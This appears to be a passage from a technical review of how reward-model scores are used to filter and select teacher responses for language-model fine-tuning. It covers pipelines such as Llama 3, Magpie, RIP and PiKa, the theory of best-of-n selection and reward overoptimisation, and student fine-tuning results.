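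Meta used the score at two points for Llama 3, one of which was selecting among sampled responses. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. The responses came from the best model of the previous round or from a specialist, such as a version trained mainly on code. In later rounds, Meta added instructions about tone and formatting before sampling, so the candidates already had some of the desired style before the reward model scored them.

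The second use was to prune the resulting data. Meta scored each example with the reward model and also had a Llama 3 model rate it, judging general English on accuracy, instruction following and tone, and code on bugs and user intention. An example passed if its reward score was in the top quartile or its Llama 3 rating was the highest possible. Meta reports "high disagreement rates" between the two signals but gives no number.

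The rule therefore keeps at least a quarter of the data, and possibly much more. If the model's rating also selected a quarter, and the two selections were independent, the rule would keep $1 - 0.75^2$, or 44%. Meta chose the combination because it had the highest recall on an internal test set, meaning it kept the largest share of the good examples. But a rule that keeps everything either signal selects can't have lower recall than either signal alone. It may have lower precision, the share of kept examples that are good, because a bad example gets in if either scorer rates it highly enough. Meta doesn't report precision.

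A high quality score could also determine which of two near-identical dialogues Meta kept during deduplication. Meta grouped similar dialogues, sorted each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, and went down the list, keeping a dialogue only if it was different enough from those already kept.

Meta combined the reward model with other filters. It used rules to remove excessive emojis and exclamation points and to limit stock apologies. It also found bugs in code that had passed rejection sampling. Meta couldn't always run this code, because many responses mixed prose with program fragments, so it used earlier Llama 3 models to grade each response on correctness and style and kept only those that passed both.

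Meta ran the code for about a million other coding dialogues, which it generated for training. Each solution had to pass a syntax check and unit tests written by the model. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them when given the errors. In maths, Meta filtered solutions by their final answers and trained separate reward models to detect invalid reasoning steps. So even in 2024, Meta used preference scores mainly where it had no better check.

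### History: thresholds and Magpie's filter menu, 2024

To build the alignment data for Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, NVIDIA scored synthetic dialogues with its own reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and dropped those below a "predetermined threshold". Over 98% of the alignment data was synthetic, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Its description of this filtering step gives neither the threshold nor the share of dialogues that passed. The reward model predicts the five HelpSteer ratings with a linear layer, much like the first stage of ArmoRM, and combines them into one score with a weighted sum. NVIDIA chose this design over training on preference pairs because it found models of this kind better at distinguishing helpfulness from length.

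A threshold compares scores across prompts, and Meta found some support for doing this in its work on Llama 2. Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward scores were well calibrated overall against their ratings. But calibration may still differ between types of prompt.

NVIDIA had Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct answer both synthetic prompts and real user prompts, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave the answers to the synthetic prompts higher helpfulness scores on average. NVIDIA's explanation is that simple prompts are easier to answer helpfully. If so, using a single score cutoff for both sets would remove more of the answers to the harder, real prompts.

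Scores also vary by type of task. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports scores from FsfairX, the reward model on which ArmoRM was built, for single-turn examples in the Tulu fine-tuning data. Maths and coding examples scored almost entirely at or above zero, with peaks between 1 and 3, while scores for information seeking, reasoning and data analysis centred closer to zero. A cutoff of 0 or 1 would therefore leave a set dominated by maths and code. *Fixing It in Post* attributes the high scores to clear prompts and good responses, but they could also arise because FsfairX generally scores those tasks higher.

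*MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used the same reward model far more leniently. It introduced Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets that later supplied most of Skywork's first preference data. A Llama 3 chat model receives only the marker that opens a user's turn, writes a plausible question, and then answers it. The 8B model produced 3 million conversations (Magpie-Air), and the 70B model produced 1 million (Magpie-Pro). Each question has only one answer, so the filter selects among whole conversations rather than among answers to the same question.

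Xu and colleagues offer eight measures to filter on: question length, answer length, task type, question quality, question difficulty, distance from the most similar question, and two measures based on the reward model. One is the answer's score, $r^*$. The other is the reward difference, $r^* - r_{\text{base}}$, where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the score of the Llama 3 base model's answer to the same question. The base model has had no chat training.

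Xu and colleagues' ready-made filters require either $r^* > -12$ or a reward difference above 0. The −12 cutoff is very low. In the Tulu data, *Fixing It in Post* treats scores of −3 and below from the same reward model as a sign of a problem. Xu and colleagues suggest using the score to remove failures such as repetitions and refusals, which is consistent with such a low cutoff. The reward difference is easier to interpret because it compares two answers to the same question. But a difference above 0 is a modest requirement when the competing answer comes from a model without chat training.

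Most of the Magpie filters end by keeping the conversations with the longest answers. The standard filter for Magpie-Air keeps 300,000 conversations, or 10% of the total, and most of those for Magpie-Pro keep 300,000, or 30%. Two of the Magpie-Pro filters differ only in this last step, which reduces 338,000 conversations to 300,000 by removing the 11% with the shortest answers. The removed conversations had already met every other condition, so describing such a dataset as "reward-filtered" omits a direct preference for length. None of the filters produced the best student model on every benchmark.

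### 2025 variants: discarding prompts and choosing among expert answers

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, use reward scores to decide which prompts to keep. The name stands for Rejecting Instruction Preferences. Their premise is that an unclear prompt leads to poor responses and to responses that vary widely in quality. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and ArmoRM scored them. Let $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, and $\ell_{\min}$ the length of the lowest-scoring response. The best-performing version keeps the prompt if

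$$r_{\min} > m_1, \qquad \ell_{\min} > m_2, \qquad r_{\max} - r_{\min} < m_3,$$

where $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the medians of the three quantities over all prompts. Each condition alone would keep half the prompts. If the three were independent, about 2,500 prompts would meet all of them, but 4,538 did, or 23%. Some overlap is natural, because a prompt whose worst response scores well has less room for a large gap.

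Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 and a large Llama model to grade the prompts. The share that both rated low quality fell from 22.9% to 8.9% after filtering. The share of potentially unsafe prompts fell from 12.27% to zero, because the worst responses to such prompts tend to be short and low-scoring. Removing these prompts may not make the trained model safer, since it also gives the model fewer chances to learn when to refuse. Yu and colleagues did not use safety criteria in the reward, and they call for safety evaluations. They also found that prompts with a large reward gap, many of them about coding or other technical subjects, were not necessarily bad.

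In RIP, the model trains on its own responses using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from both the best and the worst response instead of only imitating the best. RIP is therefore not strictly a filter for distillation, but its prompt filter does transfer between models. Yu and colleagues also used responses from the 8B model to choose prompts for a 70B model, and got better results than with no filtering.

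*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the basic recipe of sampling from a teacher and keeping the best response. It used GPT-4o to write difficult questions from the point of view of specialists such as doctors and engineers, then removed unsafe or uninformative ones. GPT-4o wrote several answers to each remaining question, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored them, and the highest-scoring answer went into a training set of 30,000 examples. An analysis of 5,000 prompts used five answers each, which would mean keeping 20% of the answers.

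Best-of-n selection leaves the mix of questions unchanged. Yin and colleagues also tried selecting across questions, taking the 30,000 examples from Magpie-Pro that the same Skywork model scored highest. GPT-4o rated the difficulty of Magpie-Pro's questions at 2.65 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.01 for the selected ones and 7.39 for PiKa's. In this case, selecting by score didn't favour easier questions, contrary to what NVIDIA's results might suggest, but it didn't pick many hard ones either.

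### Present practice in 2025 and 2026

PiKa shows that a scalar reward model can still select a teacher's answers to open-ended questions. Its default scorer is one of Skywork's 2025 models, and replacing it with ArmoRM made only a small difference to the student models. The dataset leaves out maths and code reasoning, where a developer could check the answers instead of scoring them.

*SimCT* (2026) covers only maths and code, and its selection procedure uses no reward model. Its main subject is on-policy distillation, but it first prepares each student by SFT on the teacher's responses. The teachers are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini-instruct. For each prompt, the teacher writes eight responses, and the selection works as follows:

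- For maths, a program compares the final answer with the reference, treating equivalent fractions and algebraic forms as equal.
- For code, the response must pass the dataset's unit tests, with limits on time and memory.
- Where no such check is available, rules require a complete answer in the expected format of no more than 4,096 tokens, and reject unfinished reasoning and repeated boilerplate.
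- If several responses pass, the shortest one goes into the training set.

This produces 10,000 examples per teacher, 5,800 in maths and 4,200 in code, and keeps at most one response in eight. The preference for short responses is the opposite of Magpie's last step. *SimCT* justifies it as a way to reduce wordiness and the teacher's incidental style. The preference would also have excluded the coding response that Tiwari and colleagues found, which contained thousands of tokens of unrelated code. But a short solution may leave out steps that would help a student learn, and the tests don't measure that.

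Some pipelines use a prompted judge instead of a reward model. *Fixing It in Post* replaces FsfairX with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for multi-turn conversations, because the original scoring procedure handles only single turns. The Llama model rates responses from 0 to 5. Yu and colleagues also ran their prompt filter with a 405B Llama model in place of ArmoRM, averaging ten ratings for each response, and the filter again worked well. A 405B judge needs far more compute per response than an 8B reward model, and the difference adds up when each prompt has 64 responses.

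These are research pipelines, so they don't show how common each filter is among the companies that train the largest open models. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook, calls filtering a teacher's responses crucial. He also names Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as leading models trained with newer forms of distillation, but this doesn't show how their developers chose any SFT data they used. A developer who uses on-policy distillation may still filter teacher responses for the stage before it, as SimCT does.

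### The missing comparisons

Few of these pipelines include a control student trained on the same amount of unfiltered data.

| Pipeline | Selection | Share kept | Comparison without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2* (history) | Highest reward score per prompt | One answer per prompt, from an unstated number | None described |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, sampling (history) | Highest reward score per prompt | 3–10% | None described |
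| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, pruning (history) | Top quartile of reward scores or top model rating | At least 25% | None described |
| *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (history) | Reward score above an unstated threshold | Not given | None described with the filter |
| Xu and colleagues, Magpie (history) | Reward score or difference, other measures, usually then length | 10% (Air), 20–34% (Pro) | Unfiltered set of equal size |
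| Yu and colleagues, RIP | Lowest score, its response's length, and score gap | 23% of prompts | Unfiltered prompts, at several sizes |
| Yin and colleagues, PiKa | Highest reward score per prompt | One answer per prompt | None without a reward model |
| *SimCT* | Answer checks or rules, then shortest | At most one in eight | None described |

Even the two comparisons with unfiltered data leave the reward model's contribution unclear. Magpie's filters also remove duplicates and select for question quality, difficulty, and usually length, so any of these could account for a better student. Yu and colleagues removed prompts and trained with DPO, so their comparison doesn't test whether SFT on a teacher's best answer beats SFT on a random one. Yin and colleagues swapped ArmoRM for Skywork and showed that the choice between these two reward models mattered little in that setting, but a random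 choice among GPT-4o's answers might have worked almost as well.

The companies may have run such tests privately. Lambert notes that many choices in rejection sampling, such as whether to keep only one response per prompt, are settled by experiment. Meta did report that benchmark performance initially fell when it required a perfect score from its code judge, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the hardest prompts. Meta then revised the responses to some of those prompts until they passed.

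## Theory: what keeping the top-scoring responses does to a dataset

Few pipelines compare filtered data with unfiltered data, but probability theory gives a rough estimate of how much a filter should change the data. For best-of-n selection, the change in a given trait depends on how many responses the filter chooses from and how strongly the score correlates with that trait among responses to the same prompt.

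### How far best-of-n moves a trait

Take one prompt and all the responses that the teacher might write to it. Let $S$ be a response's score and $T$ any other trait, such as its true quality or its length. Write $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for their means and standard deviations, and $\rho$ for the correlation between them. If $S$ and $T$ are jointly normal, the average trait changes in a straight line with the score:

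$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S=s] = \mu_T + \rho\,\sigma_T\,\frac{s-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}.$$

Best-of-n looks only at the score, so the kept response has, on average, the trait value that this line gives for the winning score. The winning score lies on average $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal variables. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{kept}}] - \mu_T = \rho\, m_n\, \sigma_T .$$

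The table shows this calculation for a score that correlates 0.5 with quality and 0.3 with length. Both correlations are made up for illustration, since the real ones differ between reward models.

| $n$ | $m_n$ | Rise in quality ($\rho=0.5$) | Rise in length ($\rho=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.28 SD | 0.17 SD |
| 5 | 1.163 | 0.58 SD | 0.35 SD |
| 10 | 1.539 | 0.77 SD | 0.46 SD |
| 30 | 2.043 | 1.02 SD | 0.61 SD |
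| 100 | 2.508 | 1.25 SD | 0.75 SD |

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) derives the same result for true quality in a model where responses are normally distributed and both rewards are linear. It also gives the textbook approximation $m_n \approx \sqrt{2\log n}$, which is accurate only for very large $n$. At $n=5$, the approximation gives 1.79, which is about 54% too high.

A rise of 0.58 standard deviations puts the average kept response at about the 72nd percentile of the teacher's output. The kept responses still vary a lot, and roughly a quarter of them are worse than the teacher's average. The score also overstates the improvement. If the score equals true quality plus an independent normal error, only a fraction $\rho^2$ of its rise is a rise in quality, or a quarter when $\rho=0.5$.

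Some of the rise in length may come from selecting better responses rather than from length bias. If length and quality have a correlation of 0.4, a score that correlates 0.5 with quality and responds only to quality would still correlate 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 with length. Only the excess over 0.2 would show that the score rewards length itself.

When $\rho=0$, the formula gives no change at any $n$. Under joint normality, uncorrelated traits are also independent, so the filter leaves the trait's whole distribution unchanged, which is one exact meaning of "blind spot". The same holds for yes-or-no traits, which can't be normally distributed, as long as they are independent of the score. If 4% of a teacher's responses to a prompt contain an invented citation and the score is independent of this, then 4% of the kept responses will contain one, whether the filter chooses from 5 or 5,000. A negative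 correlation between the score and a desirable trait, such as citation accuracy, is worse because filtering then makes the fault more common.

Joint normality implies that keeping the lowest-scoring of five responses should lower quality by as much as keeping the highest-scoring one raises it. Xu and colleagues trained students on both kinds of dataset and on ordinary samples. For both base models they tested, the lowest-scoring responses did more harm than the highest-scoring ones did good. This is only indirect evidence against joint normality, because students' benchmark results needn't change in proportion to the quality of their data. But the asymmetry would make sense if ArmoRM were better at spotting bad responses than at choosing between good ones. In that case, the formula is likely to be too optimistic about best-of-5.

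### How far the kept responses drift from the teacher's

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the kept responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is after filtering than before. It is zero if filtering leaves the distribution of responses unchanged.

For best-of-n, the calculation takes two lines. Let $u$ be the share of the teacher's responses that a given response outscores. For this response to win, the other $n-1$ must all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ samples could be the winner. Selection therefore makes the response $n u^{n-1}$ times as common, and averaging the logarithm over the winners gives

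$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 0.81 for $n=5$ and 2.43 for $n=30$, the largest $n$ Meta usually used for Llama 3. Exponentiating these values gives the typical increase in a kept response's likelihood compared with before selection, which is about 2.2 times under best-of-5 and about 11 times under best-of-30.

This expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers long treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove this in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024). If a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as $n$ increases. The expression fails there because the samples repeat. When no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so at $n=5$ the expression is nearly exact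 for essays and much less so for one-word answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same upper bound by a different proof.

The divergence depends on $n$ but not on how accurately the score measures quality, so a random score moves the data as far as a perfect one. Beirami and colleagues also show that a best-of-n response scores higher than a fresh response under the reward model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, or 83% at $n=5$. If the score correlates 0.5 with quality, the kept response at $n=5$ is better than a fresh one only about two-thirds of the time.

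The factor $nu^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$, so best-of-5 can't make any kind of response more than five times as common. The reward model's mean squared error on the kept responses is therefore at most five times its mean squared error on the teacher's ordinary output. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) traces best-of-n's weakness to the difference between these two populations, because a reward model can be accurate on typical responses and wrong about the ones it selects. The two populations overlap heavily at $n=5$, but at $n=1{,}000$ this bound guarantees almost nothing because it allows the error to be 1,000 times larger.

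### Why a cutoff can select prompts instead of responses

Suppose that a reward model's scores all rise by some amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the response. The Bradley-Terry probability for two responses to that prompt becomes

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

exactly as before. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition. More data doesn't remove the ambiguity. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, whose main theorem concerns what audits of a corrected score can certify, comparisons determine the reward only up to such a shift, whatever the sample size.

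Here are two hypothetical reward models that differ only by a shift of 2 on the second prompt:

| Response | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake recipe, first | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Pancake recipe, second | 6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pancake recipe, third | 7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fix for a software bug, first | 6 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Fix for a software bug, second | 7 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Fix for a software bug, third | 9 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

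The two models have the same training loss on every same-prompt comparison. Best-of-3 keeps the third recipe and the third bug fix with either model. A threshold of 1.0 keeps all six responses with model B, but with model A it keeps every recipe and drops every bug fix, including the best response in the table.

Suppose that scores are normally distributed and that a share $v$ of their variance comes from such offsets between prompts, which don't reflect quality. Keeping the top fifth of a large pool raises the average score by 1.40 standard deviations of the pool. But compared with other responses to the same prompt, the kept responses are on average only $1.40\sqrt{1-v}$ within-prompt standard deviations better. Once $v$ exceeds about 0.31, this is less than the 1.163 from best-of-5, which also keeps a fifth of the data.

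In practice, the offsets won't be completely arbitrary. One network scores every prompt, and what it learns about good answers to one question carries over to similar questions. But the loss doesn't enforce a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both responses in a training pair to answer the same prompt. It models scores as normally distributed, with a separate mean and variance for each prompt, and shows that pairs from different prompts differ more in score on average, which makes them easier to label correctly. Training on such pairs would also constrain the offsets between prompts.

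A less demanding remedy is to subtract the prompt's average score over several samples, which cancels the prompt's offset $c(x)$. Magpie's reward difference also cancels it, but adds some noise from the base model's single answer. In the RIP prompt filter, offsets affect the condition on the lowest score but not the condition on the gap between the best and worst scores.

### When more samples make the data worse

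Under joint normality, any score with a positive correlation keeps improving the data as $n$ grows. Experiments show otherwise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller ones, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then selected responses with the small models and scored the winners with the large one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed

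$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the small model's errors reduce that rate as $d$ grows. The true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$.

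Small filters can capture most of the possible gain. If the peak were at $n=1{,}000$, where $d$ is about 2.43, best-of-5 would already give 60% of the largest possible gain and best-of-30 would give 87%. Single prompts follow the curve much less closely. Gao and colleagues show the responses that a 12-million-parameter reward model picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples it picked "A sponge", from 30 a sentence about stirring liquids, and from 100 a description of a tornado. The small model scored both later picks higher than "A sponge", but the large model scored them lower.

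Normally distributed errors can't cause this decline, since they only reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length even where it no longer helps.

More recent results suggest that the peak can come early. With a quarter of the preference labels wrong, about the rate at which human labellers disagree, best-of-n got worse above $n=16$, according to an experiment by Dubois and colleagues that *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites. Meta's 10 to 30 samples fall on both sides of that figure. Yu, Wu and Block sampled up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project:

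| Benchmark | Accuracy at the best $n$ | Accuracy at $n=512$ |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Subtracting a penalty from the scores of responses that were unusual for the reward model reduced the drop on GSM8K from 7.7 points to 1.5. That fits the explanation that overrated responses tend to be atypical.

For problems with a right answer, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Even when scores are normally distributed, a larger $n$ can hurt if the scores of incorrect answers vary more. Suppose that half of a teacher's answers are correct, and that scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation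 2 for incorrect ones. A correct answer then wins 59% of the time at $n=2$ or 3, but this has already fallen to 56% at $n=5$ and is only 29% at $n=30$. The rate falls because most of the very highest scores go to incorrect answers, even though correct answers score higher on average.

The fault must come from how the reward model ranks the responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for best-of-n, but not necessarily for reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the scores also matter. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) develops the theory for scores with errors. According to the summary in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), it concludes that for a fixed amount of error in the reward model, best-of-n overoptimises when $n$ is large.

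A better-trained reward model can support a larger $n$. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of preference pairs and $p$ the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-5, $K$ is the smaller term unless the preference data contain fewer than about 1.2 relevant responses per prompt. For best-of-1,000, the figure is about 370. At small $n$, then, the number of samples limits the gain before the amount of preference data does, though more data can still raise $\rho$. The proof assumes independent normal qualities, which real responses won't have. Even so, its predicted growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$ matched experiments on up to 300,000 pairs closely, with $n$ tuned for each reward model up to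 8,192.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a threshold filter directly. It writes the score as true quality $V$ plus an error $X$, and examines how the average quality of the responses that pass changes as the cutoff rises without limit. The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

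If the error is independent of quality and has light enough tails, as a normal error does, a high enough cutoff makes the average quality of the kept responses arbitrarily high, as long as quality has no upper limit. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and quality is not, average quality falls back to its unfiltered level as the cutoff rises, because a very high score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality.

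Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly didn't find them. One model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed with a slight skew towards low scores. Its results on random tokens were ambiguous. But these tests measured the whole score rather than the error alone, and the Llama texts began with random tokens instead of a user's question.

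Light tails don't guarantee that a stricter cutoff keeps helping if the error depends on quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality is standard normal, and only responses within one standard deviation of the average have any error, which is normal and centred on zero. At a very high cutoff, nearly every response that passes comes from this middle group. Kwa and colleagues say average quality approaches 0 as the cutoff rises, but it should approach 1, because a high cutoff still favours the better responses within the group. Either way, a stricter cutoff eventually stops helping. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall.

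A single-pass filter stays far from these limits. In the worst case, where the reward model always ranks a flaw first, a flaw in 2% of a teacher's responses will appear in $1-0.98^n$ of those kept by choosing the best of $n$. That is 9.6% at $n=5$, 45% at $n=30$ and 87% at $n=100$. Keeping the top tenth of a pool can raise the share to 20%, and keeping the top quarter can raise it to 8%. The size of the scoring error doesn't matter as long as the flawed response ranks first. Light filtering therefore prevents a collapse, but it can still make a rare flaw several times more common.

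### Repeated rounds of curation

The cap applies to one round. If a model trained on selected responses then writes the next set of candidates, the changes compound. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which a model generates $K$ samples, a chooser picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, and the next model trains only on the picks. (Here $K$ is the number of samples, not the KL divergence.) If each model learns its training distribution perfectly and the reward has a maximum $r_*$, then

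$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}} .$$

The average reward rises as long as the samples differ in reward, and these differences eventually vanish. If the first model gives some probability to outputs with the maximum reward, the loop converges to only those outputs, in their original proportions, and eliminates all others, however useful.

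In the limit of large $K$, each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^r$. A style whose reward is 0.2 higher than that of an equally good alternative would go from 50% of the data to 55% after one round, 88% after ten and 98% after twenty. Ferbach and colleagues show that $t$ such rounds give the same result as reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of $\beta=1/t$. Repeated filtering therefore removes the protection of using the score only once. A small $K$ slows the process, because no output can become more than $K$ times as common in a round.

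If every round of training includes data from a fixed source, the model stays within a bounded distance of that source while its reward still rises. Meta did something similar to fix the loss of rhyming in Llama 2, although the older samples it brought back had also been filtered.

Experiments on small image models agree with the theory. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a model retrained on a curated selection of its own pictures produced more and more aeroplanes, the class the simulated users liked best. When an attacker tampered with the choices, adding a limited amount of real data did not undo the damage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' preferences change along with the model instead of assuming a fixed reward. It identifies a further risk that the preferences drift, and tests its theory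 on news text from GPT-2 as well as on images.

Ordinary distillation performs only the first step of this loop, because the teacher stays fixed and the student trains once. Under the normal model, best-of-5 selection with a correlation of 0.5 keeps 93% of the standard deviation in quality within a prompt, so one pass removes little diversity. The loop continues only if the student later serves as a teacher, or if developers use its filtered output to train the next reward model.

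## Fine-tuning experiments: what students gain from higher-scoring data

The theory predicts how a filter changes a dataset, but not how much a student gains from the change. To measure the gain, researchers train students on selected and unselected data and compare the results. Most of these experiments use AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder ones. In both benchmarks, a judge model, usually a version of GPT-4, compares the student's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the student wins. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

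### Best, random and worst of five

The cleanest comparison is the best-of-five experiment by Xu and colleagues, which used one teacher, Gemma-2-9b-it, and the same prompts throughout. They trained some students on the responses ArmoRM scored highest and others on those it scored lowest. One set of control students learned from ordinary samples at the same temperature, and another from greedy responses, in which the teacher always picks the most likely next token. The average in this table is the mean of the length-controlled win rate and the Arena-Hard win rate.

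| Training responses | Minitron-4B: AlpacaEval 2 | Minitron-4B: Arena-Hard | Minitron-4B: average | Qwen2.5-3B: AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-3B: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-3B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring of five | 15.94 | 11.9 | 13.92 | 13.83 | 21.0 | 17.42 |
| Random sample | 15.71 | 11.8 | 13.76 | 13.43 | 20.1 | 16.77 |
| Greedy | 16.13 | 11.0 | 13.57 | 13.78 | 19.4 | 16.59 |
| Lowest-scoring of five | 13.02 | 11.0 | 12.01 | 12.37 | 17.9 | 15.14 |

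Compared with fine-tuning on random samples, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring responses raised the average by 0.17 points for Minitron and 0.65 for Qwen. Fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring responses reduced it by 1.75 and 1.63. Avoiding the lowest-scoring responses therefore mattered much more than selecting the highest-scoring ones.

The gains from best-of-five are also hard to tell from noise. Xu and colleagues trained Minitron four times on different random subsets of 80,000 prompts, and the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.375, so the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.53. The gain from the best responses is 0.3 times that size for Minitron and 1.2 times for Qwen, while the loss from the worst responses is more than three times that size. This is a rough comparison, because the four runs used different prompts and the best-of-five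 experiment kept them the same.

A randomly chosen response is equally likely to hold any of the five ranks. If a student's average after training on random responses were the mean of its averages after training on each rank alone, the three middle ranks would have to average about 14.3 for Minitron and 17.1 for Qwen. The top rank gave 13.9 and 17.4. The effects of mixing ranks may not be additive, but the calculation suggests that dropping the lowest-scoring response and picking at random from the other four might work about as well as best-of-five.

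Greedy responses take the least compute because they need only one response per prompt and no reward model. Best-of-five beat them by 0.36 and 0.83 points, but took five times the compute for generation, plus the scoring. Minitron's length-controlled win rate was highest with greedy responses, though.

### Magpie's raw and filtered sets

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on raw and filtered Magpie datasets of equal size. Filtering improved every measure for Magpie-Pro, which a 70B Llama model generated. For Magpie-Air, which the 8B model generated, filtering raised the AlpacaEval 2 results but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate.

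| Training data | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air, raw | 300,000 | 21.99 | 21.65 | 15.8 |
| Air, raw | 3 million | 22.96 | 21.09 | 16.1 |
| Air, filtered | 300,000 | 22.66 | 23.99 | 14.9 |
| Pro, raw | 300,000 | 21.65 | 22.19 | 15.9 |
| Pro, raw | 1 million | 24.16 | 23.93 | 16.7 |
| Pro, standard filter | 300,000 | 25.08 | 29.47 | 18.9 |
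| Pro, Filter 2 | 300,000 | 25.15 | 26.50 | 18.9 |
| Pro, Filter 4 | 300,000 | 24.20 | 25.33 | 17.9 |
| Pro, Filter 5 | 338,000 | 24.85 | 25.12 | 18.4 |

The filters use other criteria besides the reward score, and the preference for long answers probably explains part of these gains. On Magpie-Pro, the standard filter raised the ordinary win rate by 7.3 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 3.4.

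The raw sets are also a slightly unfair control. They contain the first 300,000 conversations, whereas the filters selected from the full collections, which include many questions generated at higher temperatures. Xu and colleagues found that such questions are harder and more varied. The standard filter's length-controlled gain shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.9 when the comparison is a student trained on all one million Pro conversations. For Air, the student trained on all three million conversations did better than the filtered one on both the length-controlled measure and Arena-Hard. A filter that matches the full collection with a third or a tenth of the data still saves a lot of training, even if it doesn't produce a better student.

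Filter 5, which is Filter 2 without the final length step, helps to separate length from the rest. Its student still beat the raw 300,000 by 3.2 points on the length-controlled measure and 2.5 on Arena-Hard. Adding the length step gained a further 0.3 and 0.5 points, well within the noise. So most of this filter's benefit doesn't depend on the length step. But that step removed only 11% of the conversations, so this is a weak test of length selection. (Filter 5's results against a second baseline, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are identical to the standard filter's to two decimals, which looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored.)

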